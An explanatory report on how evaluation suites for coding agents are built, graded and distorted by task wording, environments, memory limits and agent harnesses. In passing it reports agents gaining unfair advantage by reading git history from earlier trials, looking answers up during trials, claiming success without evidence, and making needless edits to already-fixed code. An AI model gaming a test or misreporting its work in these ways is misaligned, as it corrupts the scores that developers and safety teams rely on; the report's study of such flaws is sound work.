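# How evaluation suites for coding agents are built and why they are hard to make reliable

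## What an evaluation suite for coding agents consists of

An evaluation suite for coding agents is a set of programming tasks, each with an environment to work in and a way to grade the result. AI companies run their models on these suites and publish the share of tasks solved. Companies that build programming tools on these models often keep private suites to check whether a new model or a reworded prompt improves or worsens the tool. Researchers usually call a public suite a benchmark.

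A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it work on a body of code. The model requests a file or a command, the software carries out the request and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. An agent may repeat this loop a hundred times before it submits its work.

Older tests of programming ability used one prompt, one response and one check for each problem. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) described the problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark at the time, as mostly self-contained and solvable in a few lines of code. A coding agent changes files and runs programs as it works, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The agent's own account of what it did is also poor evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for agent developers, gives the example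 of a flight-booking agent that says "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Similarly, if a coding agent says it has fixed a bug, someone still has to run the code. Agents also sometimes succeed in ways that the task's author did not foresee. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed one booking task even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the expected one.

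### One bug, from report to verdict

SWE-bench set the pattern for several later suites. Jimenez and colleagues built it from the history of open-source Python projects. They collected issues (bug reports and feature requests) from GitHub, where many such projects keep their code, and paired each issue with the pull request, or proposed code change, that resolved it. One of the tasks, django-11099, concerns Django, a popular framework for building websites.

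Django checks a new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters, the `+` after them allows one or more, and the `$` marks the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so "joe" followed by a newline counted as a valid username. Grosse reported the problem to the Django project in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and suggested using `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only the very start and the very end.

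An agent attempting the task receives the text of that report and a copy of Django from just before the fix. In SWE-bench's Django tasks, the copies average more than 6,000 files and about 407,000 lines of code. The agent does not receive the tests used to grade its solution.

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarizes how two agents handled this bug. System A found the right file and changed the two lines that held the pattern. It wrote two test scripts that crashed because they lacked Django's settings, then a third that tested the new pattern by itself, and the pattern correctly rejected a name with a trailing newline. System A submitted its work without running Django's existing tests and left all three scripts behind. The full record of this two-line change is nearly 99,000 characters long. System B compared the old and new patterns on sample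 names, made the same edit and no other changes, and ran Django's authentication tests, all 494 of which passed.

Both agents used the pattern from the bug report, which starts with `\A` and ends with `\Z`. According to the discussion under Grosse's report, the human contributor checked that `^` and `\A` behave identically in Django's configuration, went back to `^`, and kept only the new ending. The resulting pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, is the task's reference solution. Researchers call a reference solution the gold patch when it is a code change.

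Grading does not compare the agent's code with the gold patch. It relies on hidden tests, which Jimenez and colleagues took from the same pull request as the fix. When they built the suite, they ran those tests once without the gold patch and once with it, and noted every result. Tests that went from failing to passing show whether the bug has gone. Tests that passed both times show whether the rest of the code still works. To grade an attempt, the evaluation software then does the following:

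1. It resets the repository to its state before the fix.
2. It activates the Python version and libraries that suit that release of Django, and installs Django.
3. It adds the hidden tests.
4. It applies the agent's patch, meaning the file that lists the lines to add and remove. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the software tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails too, the attempt scores zero.
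5. It runs the test files that the original pull request touched and reads off a pass or a fail for each test.

For the username bug, two tests in Django's test file matter most, one for each of the two validators that used the faulty pattern. Each test gives its validator some valid names, such as "joe" or "jean-marc", and some invalid ones, including "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The test fails if the validator accepts an invalid name. Both tests fail with the old pattern. The neighbouring tests cover passwords (one checks that Django rejects a seven-character password when the minimum is eight), and a fix for usernames should not change their results.

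An agent resolves a task only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing result counts as a failure. In the median SWE-bench task, one test has to change from fail to pass and 51 have to keep passing, so a single test is often the only evidence that the agent solved the actual problem. The suite's score is the percentage of tasks that the agent resolves.

Johnson and Helm do not give the verdicts for their two agents, but both patches should pass, because `\A` and `^` do the same thing here. System A is not penalized for skipping Django's tests. System B probably ran more of them than the grading does. If the hidden tests had compared the text of the pattern with the gold patch, both agents would have failed despite writing correct code, a false fail. The opposite error, a false pass, is also possible. A patch that banned every name beginning with "trailingnewline" would pass both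 username tests without fixing the bug.

### Trials, runs and two kinds of harness

Different teams use the same word for different things, so this report uses definitions close to Anthropic's. A task is one problem with its instruction, starting state and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, such as System A's attempt at the username bug. A run is one pass of an agent through the whole suite, with one trial per task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results; papers also call it a trace or a trajectory. A grader decides whether a trial succeeded. SWE-bench uses tests for this, but a grader can also be a person, or a language model with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and one task can have several graders.

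The word "harness" can be confusing because it refers to two separate pieces of software. The agent harness, or scaffold, gives a model its prompts, tools and working loop. The evaluation harness starts the trials, records them, grades them and adds up the scores. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes an experiment that used both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted command-line tasks inside an agent harness, Terminus 2, which turned the model's decisions into keystrokes in a terminal. A separate evaluation harness, Harbor, checked the results and calculated the pass rate, which was 21 out of 36 tasks.

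A score measures a model and its agent harness together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, or harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) noted that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness that fetched files by search to 28.3% with a harness called CodeR.

Newer models depend less on the harness they run in, but it still affects their scores. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tested the small model GPT-5.4-mini in two agent harnesses. It solved 38.3% of tasks in Terminus 2, which offers little more than a command line, and 50.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus 2. A reader who saw only the small model's Codex CLI score and the larger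 model's Terminus 2 score would conclude that the models were equally good. Limits on the length of a trial also matter. When Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page moved to a better scaffold, new environments and new token limits (caps on how much text a model may process), scores rose significantly for models that had not changed.

Suites also differ in purpose. A capability suite holds tasks that agents still find hard, and its pass rate should start low to leave room for measurable improvement. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent already solves reliably. Anthropic recommends keeping the pass rate on these tasks near 100%, so that any drop signals that something has broken. As agents improve, tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite. A bug whose report spells out the fix, like the Django username bug, is now useful mainly as a regression task.

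### The public suites

SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, including 850 from Django. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no agent loop, so it had to write each patch in a single attempt, using files that a text search had selected.

Part of the difficulty came from tasks that nobody could have solved from the issue text alone. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks and, together with the suite's creators, released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became the standard figure in model announcements. By Anthropic's account, they rose from 40% to above 80% in about a year. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

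OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder suite from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Terminal-Bench has broader tasks, in which the agent does a whole job at the command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. Version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task: an instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment that starts the same every time), a set of tests and a reference solution.

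The company Datacurve released DeepSWE in 2026 in an attempt to avoid the problems of tasks recycled from GitHub history. (It is unrelated to DeepSWE-preview, a 2025 model.) People wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 active repositories in five languages. Epoch AI notes that each task has a hand-written program that checks what the code does, so the agent can choose how to implement it. All current entries use the same agent harness, so differences in score come mostly from the models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has replaced a component based on SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, as AI Engineer (2026) reported from a conference talk.

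CursorBench is the private suite of Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that its tasks come from real sessions of the company's engineers, with the short, vague instructions that people type. One task is a pasted error message and the single word "fix". Cursor publishes the scores, but outsiders cannot inspect the suite as they can SWE-bench, so they have to take more of the result on trust.

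### Who relies on the scores, and what can distort them

Model developers use evaluation scores to track their own progress and to advertise it. Product teams use them to catch problems before customers do. Anthropic added evaluations to Claude Code, its coding agent, first for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, and later for behaviors such as over-engineering. Buyers also rely on the scores, often through other people. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes Nate Schmidt, an engineer at Cursor whom colleagues and customers consult whenever a new model comes out.

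Evaluation results inform safety decisions as well as purchases. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its models, treated the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key component of one of its risk levels. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of that ability. If faulty tests reject good work, a buyer may pass over a decent product, which is a modest loss. The more serious error is that a safety team will underestimate what a model can do, and OpenAI gave this kind of underestimate as its reason for screening the tasks.

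Several problems can distort a coding agent's score. The report for the username bug contains everything that the hidden tests check, but other reports leave out a detail that the tests require, so even a capable agent fails. A wrong library version or too little memory can make tests fail whatever the patch contains. Graders also make mistakes, accepting incorrect patches (false passes) and rejecting correct ones (false fails). The Django fix has also been on the public internet for years, so a model may have learned it in training (contamination), or an agent may look it up during the trial, in the repository's history or on the web (answer retrieval).

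Results also vary by chance, since the same agent can solve a task in one trial and fail it in the next. Developers therefore distinguish the probability that one attempt succeeds (pass@1) from the probability that at least one of k attempts does (pass@k) or that all k do (pass^k). Even a deserved pass may be weak evidence of good work. For example, System A left three scratch scripts in Django's repository, which a maintainer would want removed before accepting the change. Suites also become saturated as agents improve, meaning that the best agents pass nearly every solvable task. The scores then no longer separate those agents, and any remaining differences may be due more to broken tasks and luck than to skill.

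## Where the tasks come from and how they are written

SWE-bench took all its tasks, including the username task, from work that open-source projects had already finished. Some later suites refined this method and others abandoned it, mostly because the contributors had never intended their work to be used as a test.

### Mining merged code changes

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files, since a contributor who edits the tests has probably added one for the fix. They then removed those that would not install or run and those in which the fix did not make any failing test pass, which left about one in forty of the original pull requests.

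Software can do nearly all of this, so mined tasks take little human labor and a suite can keep growing. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a fully automated pipeline whose first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. All the tasks date from January 2024 or later, and more were to be added monthly.

The weakness of mined tasks comes from their source material. A person who reports a bug writes for maintainers who know the project, and the contributor who fixes it writes tests for that one fix. Neither has any reason to check that a stranger could use the report to write code that passes the tests. The mined fixes are already public, and they tend to be small: *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

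For SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI still mined tasks from repositories but tried to repair these faults by hand. Deng and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) between which an issue was resolved. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the gold patch. They excluded trivial edits and took at most 100 tasks from any one repository. The remaining gold patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The suite has 731 public tasks. Scale holds back another 858 to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones, and 276 more come from private code it bought from startups.

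Software engineers then built an environment for each task by hand and refined it until the project and its tests ran. Scale ran the tests on the gold patch several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. Reviewers read every test that was supposed to go from failing to passing and removed those that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

People also rewrote the task descriptions, which now have up to three parts: a problem statement, a list of requirements and an interface. One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book ever published. Its problem statement is a request to use Google Books as a fallback source of book data when Amazon has none. The requirements include naming the new function in `scripts/affiliate_server.py` `stage_from_google_books`, and logging a warning and skipping the record if a search returns more than one book. The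 interface gives the signature and file path of each new or changed function. The reviewers used the tests to decide which details to include, so if a test checks for a particular error message, its wording is in the requirements.

### Writing tasks from scratch

In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk, Shi (2026), one of Datacurve's founding engineers, explains that DeepSWE's tasks come from a platform where programmers set challenges and compete for bounties, rather than from the history of merged changes. Many of these programmers maintain the projects they write for, so they know what a plausible next feature would be and what kind of change the project would accept. Datacurve chose repositories with more than 500 GitHub stars and active contributors, and asked experts to confirm that people use the software. The typical repository supplies one task. Nobody submits the solutions to the projects,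 as Epoch AI notes, so there is no merged fix to find.

DeepSWE's tasks are also much larger than SWE-bench Pro's. Its reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench Pro figure is Datacurve's count, which is slightly higher than Scale's own.

Writing tasks by hand takes a lot of work. Datacurve has not said how long a task takes, but there are some figures for Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are also handmade. Bercovich, a reviewer for that suite, reports in *Good Benchmarks* (2026) that some tasks took months of correspondence and well over forty hours of work between author and reviewer. If every task in a suite of DeepSWE's size took forty hours, the suite would need more than two years of one person's full-time work. Some of the work also goes into tasks that are never used. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), Bercovich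 recalls building a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP inside an emulator. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, and the task was never added to the official suite because it was too slow to run.

Handwritten tasks also reflect what their authors like to write. Shi concedes that DeepSWE has too little bug-hunting and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), although engineers spend much of their time on both. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes Terminal-Bench for including many abstract puzzles, such as computing chess moves, and *TerminalWorld* (2026) likewise finds that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do. Bercovich, however, remembers that most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were things a contributor had once had to do at work. Both accounts can be true, since a suite with dozens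 of volunteer authors will contain chess problems as well as kernel builds. Unlike handwritten tasks, though, mined tasks come with proof that somebody once wanted the change.

### Taking tasks from real use

A third source, available to companies whose agents already have customers, is the requests developers make in their real work. Cursor has a tool called Cursor Blame that traces committed code back to the request that produced it. Jain explains that each trace pairs a developer's real request with the code that the developer kept. Many of the pairs come from Cursor's own codebase, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

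The technical report describes one such task. An engineer complains that a scoring job ended with the error "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts had succeeded. The engineer points to 35 lines of code and some production logs, which include unrelated warnings from other services, and asks the agent to fix the problem. The cause was a bug in esbuild, a tool that translates newer JavaScript into an older form. The translated code did not clear its record of the first error between attempts, so that error came back at the end. It's hard to imagine someone inventing this task, and a bug report on GitHub would probably have explained much more.

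However, this material has its own biases. It comes from engineers at one company that makes coding tools, and they may not work like the company's customers. It also leaves out sessions in which the agent's work was so poor that the engineer threw it away, because the method starts from committed code.

Anthropic advises a team without a suite to collect 20 to 50 simple tasks from its bug tracker, its support queue and the checks developers already do by hand before a release, beginning with the problems that hurt users most. This takes days rather than months. So few tasks are enough early on because changes to a young product tend to have large effects, but measuring smaller improvements in a mature agent requires more and harder tasks. A team also can't use a suite of past failures to estimate how often its agent succeeds for customers, because it chose tasks that had gone wrong.

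### What a task package holds

Wherever a task comes from, it has to be written as a set of files that an evaluation harness can run. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE both use the format of Harbor, the harness from the previous section. Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as a folder with five components. The table shows what each component would contain for the Django username bug.

| Component | Purpose | Contents for the username bug |
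|---|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | The text that the agent receives | The bug report |
| `environment/` | A recipe for building the container | Django as it was before the fix, with the right Python version and libraries |
| `tests/` | A script that grades the result | The hidden tests for usernames and passwords |
| `solution/` | A reference solution | A script that applies the gold patch |
| `task.toml` | Settings and limits | Time, memory and other limits for the trial |

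The sample settings in Harbor's *Task Structure* give the agent 120 seconds, one processor, 2,048 megabytes of memory and 10,240 megabytes of storage. The tests have a separate time limit. When the tests finish, the grading script writes a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the harness reads the result from that file.

The separate folders keep task authors from accidentally copying the tests into the container, where the agent could read them. This was a common mistake in Terminal-Bench's older format, which kept the files for building the container next to everything else. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* gives this as one reason for the new layout. Harbor now copies the tests in only when it is time to grade.

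Harbor does not require a reference solution, but including one lets the task's author check the task with the Oracle agent, a stand-in that runs the reference solution. If the Oracle agent fails, the tests, the environment or the solution must be broken. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* package includes a reference solution for every task so that reviewers can check correctness, but never uses it for grading.

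### Wording a task so that the verdict is fair

A task can pass the Oracle check and still be unfair. Anthropic's guide describes one such flaw that an audit of Terminal-Bench found. If the instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look for it in one particular place, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. The reference solution would pass because its author knew the path. A working reference solution proves only that the tests accept at least one answer, so the instruction may still lack information an agent needs to reach that answer.

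Anthropic's rule is that two experts in the subject, working independently, should reach the same verdict on a task, and that the description should make clear everything the grader checks. Bercovich proposes a stricter version. If two experts each write a grader after reading only the instruction, any solution that passes one grader should also pass the other. For the script task, the two experts would have to guess a file path, and they would probably guess differently. To avoid this problem, Terminal-Bench's documentation asks task authors to specify any filenames or variables that the tests refer to.

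Bercovich values brevity in instructions because every additional word can introduce an ambiguity or a detail that the tests overlook. The advice is to describe the end state and leave the method to the agent, being "as broad as possible and as specific as necessary". The agent doesn't need to know how the tests work, as long as doing what the instruction asks is enough to pass them. If the instruction allows several reasonable approaches, the task author must either write a grader that accepts them all or narrow the instruction, which is usually easier.

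Task authors are under some pressure to break these rules, because suites need hard tasks and the quickest way to make a task hard is to leave something out. According to Bercovich, many authors start with an instruction that works and delete words until the model fails. Reviewers can catch this by putting the missing fact back. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent could guess that fact. Overly strict output formats also make tasks hard for reasons that have little to do with programming. For example, an agent can compute the right amount and fail because it added a dollar sign.

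The reference solution can also show that a task is unfair. When the task is to diagnose a fault, a fair solution first runs the commands that reveal the cause and then applies the fix. A solution that skips those commands may depend on something only the task's author knows, like the key in a decryption task.

Failed trials can also reveal broken tasks. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is more often broken than too hard. Bercovich suggests running five trials at a time and comparing the failures. A task is suspicious if several agents reach the same wrong answer, or if they fail at something other than the part meant to be difficult.

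Much of this still needs a person who knows the subject. Earlier, the Terminal-Bench project assigned reviewers at random, and they tidied up tasks whose basic idea was bad. Bercovich now wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves. When a reviewer calls a task underspecified and the author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field, the author should have to cite an authority. Language models help with reviewing but can be absurdly literal. One model flagged an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person would be under three meters tall.

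### Vague requests and full specifications

People who use coding agents rarely write instructions that would satisfy two independent experts. The suites handle this conflict very differently, as the lengths of their instructions and solutions show. The CursorBench figures are medians and the others are averages, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Suite | Source of tasks | Length of instruction | Size of reference solution |
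|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Mined | 195 words | 33 lines |
| SWE-bench Pro | Mined, then rewritten | More than 4,500 characters | 107 lines |
| DeepSWE | Written from scratch | 2,158 characters | 668 lines |
| CursorBench | Real sessions | 390 characters | 181 lines |

SWE-bench Pro went furthest towards full specification, and Deng and colleagues measured how much scores depend on the added text. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the complete description and 8.4% with only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false fails, because an agent that has to choose its own function names will often choose ones that the hidden tests don't use. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the requirements also list which files to change and which special cases to handle. Some of the drop may therefore come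 from losing that help, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. In either case, the tests are not usable without the added text, even though the paper says that the problem statement alone should be enough to solve a task.

The added text changes what the suite measures. Deng and colleagues say they are testing whether a model can carry out a detailed request, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous one. Shi objects that a checklist of functions and signatures leaves the agent with much less planning to do. DeepSWE's shorter instructions state a goal, and the agent has to work out what to change. The instructions can omit those details because the graders check behavior and ignore internal names, but Shi admits that some still hint at a method so that agents can make progress.

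CursorBench leaves its requests ambiguous. A request like the one about the scoring job allows many valid responses, and Jain complains that public suites either reject some of them or add artificial requirements to rule them out. Fixed tests would cause the same problem in CursorBench, so Cursor uses agents as graders, which moves the difficulty from wording the tasks to grading the responses. Vague requests are also slightly unrealistic in an automated trial, because a colleague could ask what the request meant, while an agent working alone has to guess.

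Bercovich thinks a task can be both short and exact if the author picks the right problem. The Windows XP instruction is only a few short paragraphs long, but it specifies the disk file, the administrator account, the network port and the condition for success, which is that the login screen appears and is accessible for monitoring. This works when success is easy to describe but hard to achieve. It works less well for tasks like the Google Books feature, which involves a dozen small design decisions. For each one, a grader has to either fix the choice in advance or accept different choices.

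A public leaderboard probably needs the fuller specifications, because companies that score badly will look for tasks to dispute. A product team has more reason to use its customers' own words, because it needs to know what happens when someone types only "fix", and it can itself read the transcripts whose grades are in doubt.

### Tasks where the agent should hold back

Almost every task described so far rewards the agent for changing code. Anthropic warns that testing only cases where a behavior should occur, or only cases where it should not, produces one-sided agents. It learned this while adding web search to its chatbot. A suite containing only questions that required a search would have favored a model that searched for nearly everything. The team therefore included both questions that the model should search for, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such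 as who founded Apple. The team revised the prompts and the suite many times to get the balance right. Cursor has a similar check for coding, which consists of questions that the agent should answer without editing any code.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to reports of bugs that have already been fixed. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the gold patch before the agent started. The right response was to leave the program alone, although agents could still edit tests and documentation. The five models tested made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Stale reports are common in practice, and the paper cites earlier research in which duplicates made up as many as 49% of all bug reports.

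They then tried to prevent unnecessary edits by rewording the prompt. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4-mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. Telling it to reproduce the bug first lowered that figure to 47.5%. Telling it to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or leave the code alone raised the figure to 88.5%, with no measurable harm on ordinary tasks where the bug was still present. A team whose suite included both kinds of task would have adopted that last prompt.

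Gloaguen and colleagues had another set of 150 tasks, in which a weaker model had already tried and failed to fix the bug. GPT-5.4-mini solved only about a quarter of these even without the weaker model's faulty patch applied. With the patch applied, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3% of cases when its prompt was the plain bug report, and in 93.6% when it was given the improved prompt.

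## The environment and the agent software around the model

An agent needs a machine with the right software installed, enough memory, and enough time to finish the task. These conditions, like the agent harness, can change the model's score even though they are not part of the model.

### One trial, one container

Most suites run every trial in its own container. Each task has a recipe that fixes the exact version of each library, and the evaluation harness uses it to build an image, a frozen copy of a complete file system. For each trial, the harness starts a new container from the image, lets the agent work until it submits or runs out of time, runs the tests and deletes the container. Harbor sets a separate time limit for building the container, so a slow download at that stage does not use up the agent's time.

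Some tasks still fail to run. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Some have tests that need internet access, which Epoch blocks, and others pair a version of a project with incompatible libraries. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, so their SWE-bench Verified scores came from slightly different sets of tasks. The effect is probably tiny. Epoch calculated that leaving out the same 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

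Faults that nobody notices do more harm, because the trial still produces a verdict. Freezing the libraries in an image doesn't help if the agent or the tests download something else during the trial. Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine tasks in its version 2.0 that relied on outside software or data that had changed since the release. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro, describe several more ways for a correct patch to fail:

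- One test needed a security library, SoftHSM, that the image lacked. The test software skipped the test, and the grader counted the skipped test as a failure.
- A tool that runs tests in parallel started up to 128 processes for small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". The repaired suite allows four.
- For projects written in Go, the grader tested the whole repository when it needed only a few packages, and some trials ran out of memory or time. The repair narrowed the tests on 253 tasks.

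### What earlier work leaves behind

Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history from earlier trials. Git records successive versions of a project's code, so its history can show an agent what an earlier one tried. The later agent's score will then be too high, because it isn't solving the task from scratch.

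Old files or cached data left by one trial can also lower scores by breaking a later one, and trials that share a machine can run out of memory together. Several failures then have one cause, so they aren't separate evidence about the agent. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks and a team runs 100 trials. If the trials are independent, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is 5 percentage points. If they instead pass or fail together in groups of ten, the 100 trials are only as informative as ten independent ones, and the standard error is about 16 points. Real dependence is rarely that complete, but a team that ignores it will overestimate the precision of its scores.

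The same problem arises between the agent and the grader when the tests run in the container the agent has just used. Python, for example, keeps compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if the source file's size and timestamp look unchanged. In Dan and colleagues' work, an agent used git to set its edits aside and then restore them. The compiled copies of the old code still looked current, so the tests ran the code without the fix. In 13 other trials, an agent rebuilt part of a project with the version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) that came with its harness. The grader used a different version and crashed.

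For their main results, Dan and colleagues now save the agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a fresh container and run the tests there. This works when the answer is a code change. If the task is to set up a server, the answer is the state of the machine, so the tests usually have to run on the machine where the agent worked.

### Memory, processors and time

A container also has limits on processor power, memory and time. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. Anthropic at first had trouble reproducing the suite's official scores, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in Anthropic's computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

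The cause was how the cluster enforced the recommendations. Software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and stops any container that exceeds a separate kill limit. Anthropic had set both the allocation and the limit to the recommended amount. Because memory use fluctuates, a brief spike above that amount was enough to end a trial that might have succeeded. The provider behind the official leaderboard, by contrast, let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

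In February 2026 Anthropic measured how much this matters by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*). The table shows three of the settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
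|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance variation |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but had no clear effect on the score (p = 0.40). Most of the trials that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut the error rate by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, so trials rescued from crashing can account for less than half of that gain. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites.

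Memory limits can favor some approaches over others, as in the task bn-fit-modify. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, which works if memory is plentiful. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves using only what comes with Python, and they can succeed under either limit. Both approaches are reasonable, but how two such models compare depends partly on a memory limit that most leaderboard readers never see.

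Anthropic found an effect in the same direction, but of a different size, with its other models. It did not rigorously test other companies' models. It also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 samples of each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. A smaller effect is expected because SWE-bench tasks need less memory. The 6-point gap also compares two extremes that few evaluators would choose. Across the moderate settings, the spread was just under 2 points, which is still as large as many gaps between neighbors on a leaderboard. Anthropic suggests being skeptical of differences below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

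It advises suite authors to specify the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately for each task, and to set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the allocation meets that condition and removes about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, however, a task file gives only one figure for memory, and whoever runs the suite chooses whether it acts as a reservation, a ceiling or both. Two teams can therefore run identical task files under different memory rules.

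Evaluators also disagree about how to count trials lost to infrastructure faults. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, count them as failures. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, leave them out of the total, although they count trials in which the agent ran out of time or steps. If 60% of trials succeed and 5.8% are lost, the score is 60% under the first rule and 63.7% under the second. Leaving lost trials out is fair when the faults occur at random, but it inflates the score when, as in Anthropic's experiment, most of the lost trials would have failed anyway. The choice hardly matters if few trials are lost, and Liu and Han lost at most three in any of their first runs.

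Time limits cause similar problems. A trial can run out of time because the model's servers are slow. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably for this reason, though it has not measured the effect. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to calibrate version 4.0 of its suite and gave every task eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never use up. A generous limit makes the score depend less on speed, but it hides the difference between an agent that takes ten minutes and one that takes all day.

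### How much the harness changes the score

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports one of the largest recorded harness effects. It tested three models on SWE-bench Verified in two agent harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent that the researchers wrote and R2E-Gym, which has more features. Each figure in the table is the average of ten runs at the model's recommended sampling settings.

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
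|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |

Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview solve about the same number of tasks in the R2E-Gym harness, but in the nano-agent harness Devstral-2 solves twice as many as DeepSWE-preview. The two models other than Devstral-2 do better in R2E-Gym, so neither harness is better for every model. DeepSWE-preview's better result in R2E-Gym is not surprising, since its developers trained it there.

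The paper does not explain the 28.6-point gap for Devstral-2, but the limits on tool calls offer a partial explanation. R2E-Gym allowed only 100 per trial, while nano-agent allowed 500. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also reports that in a version of the R2E-Gym experiment that minimized randomness in the model's choices, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of tasks on one attempt and about 60% within five. It was therefore able to solve many of the tasks in that harness, but not reliably.

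Similar limits cause several other large harness effects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and scores fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they allowed more time per task, because the models could solve the tasks in Terminus 2 but took longer.

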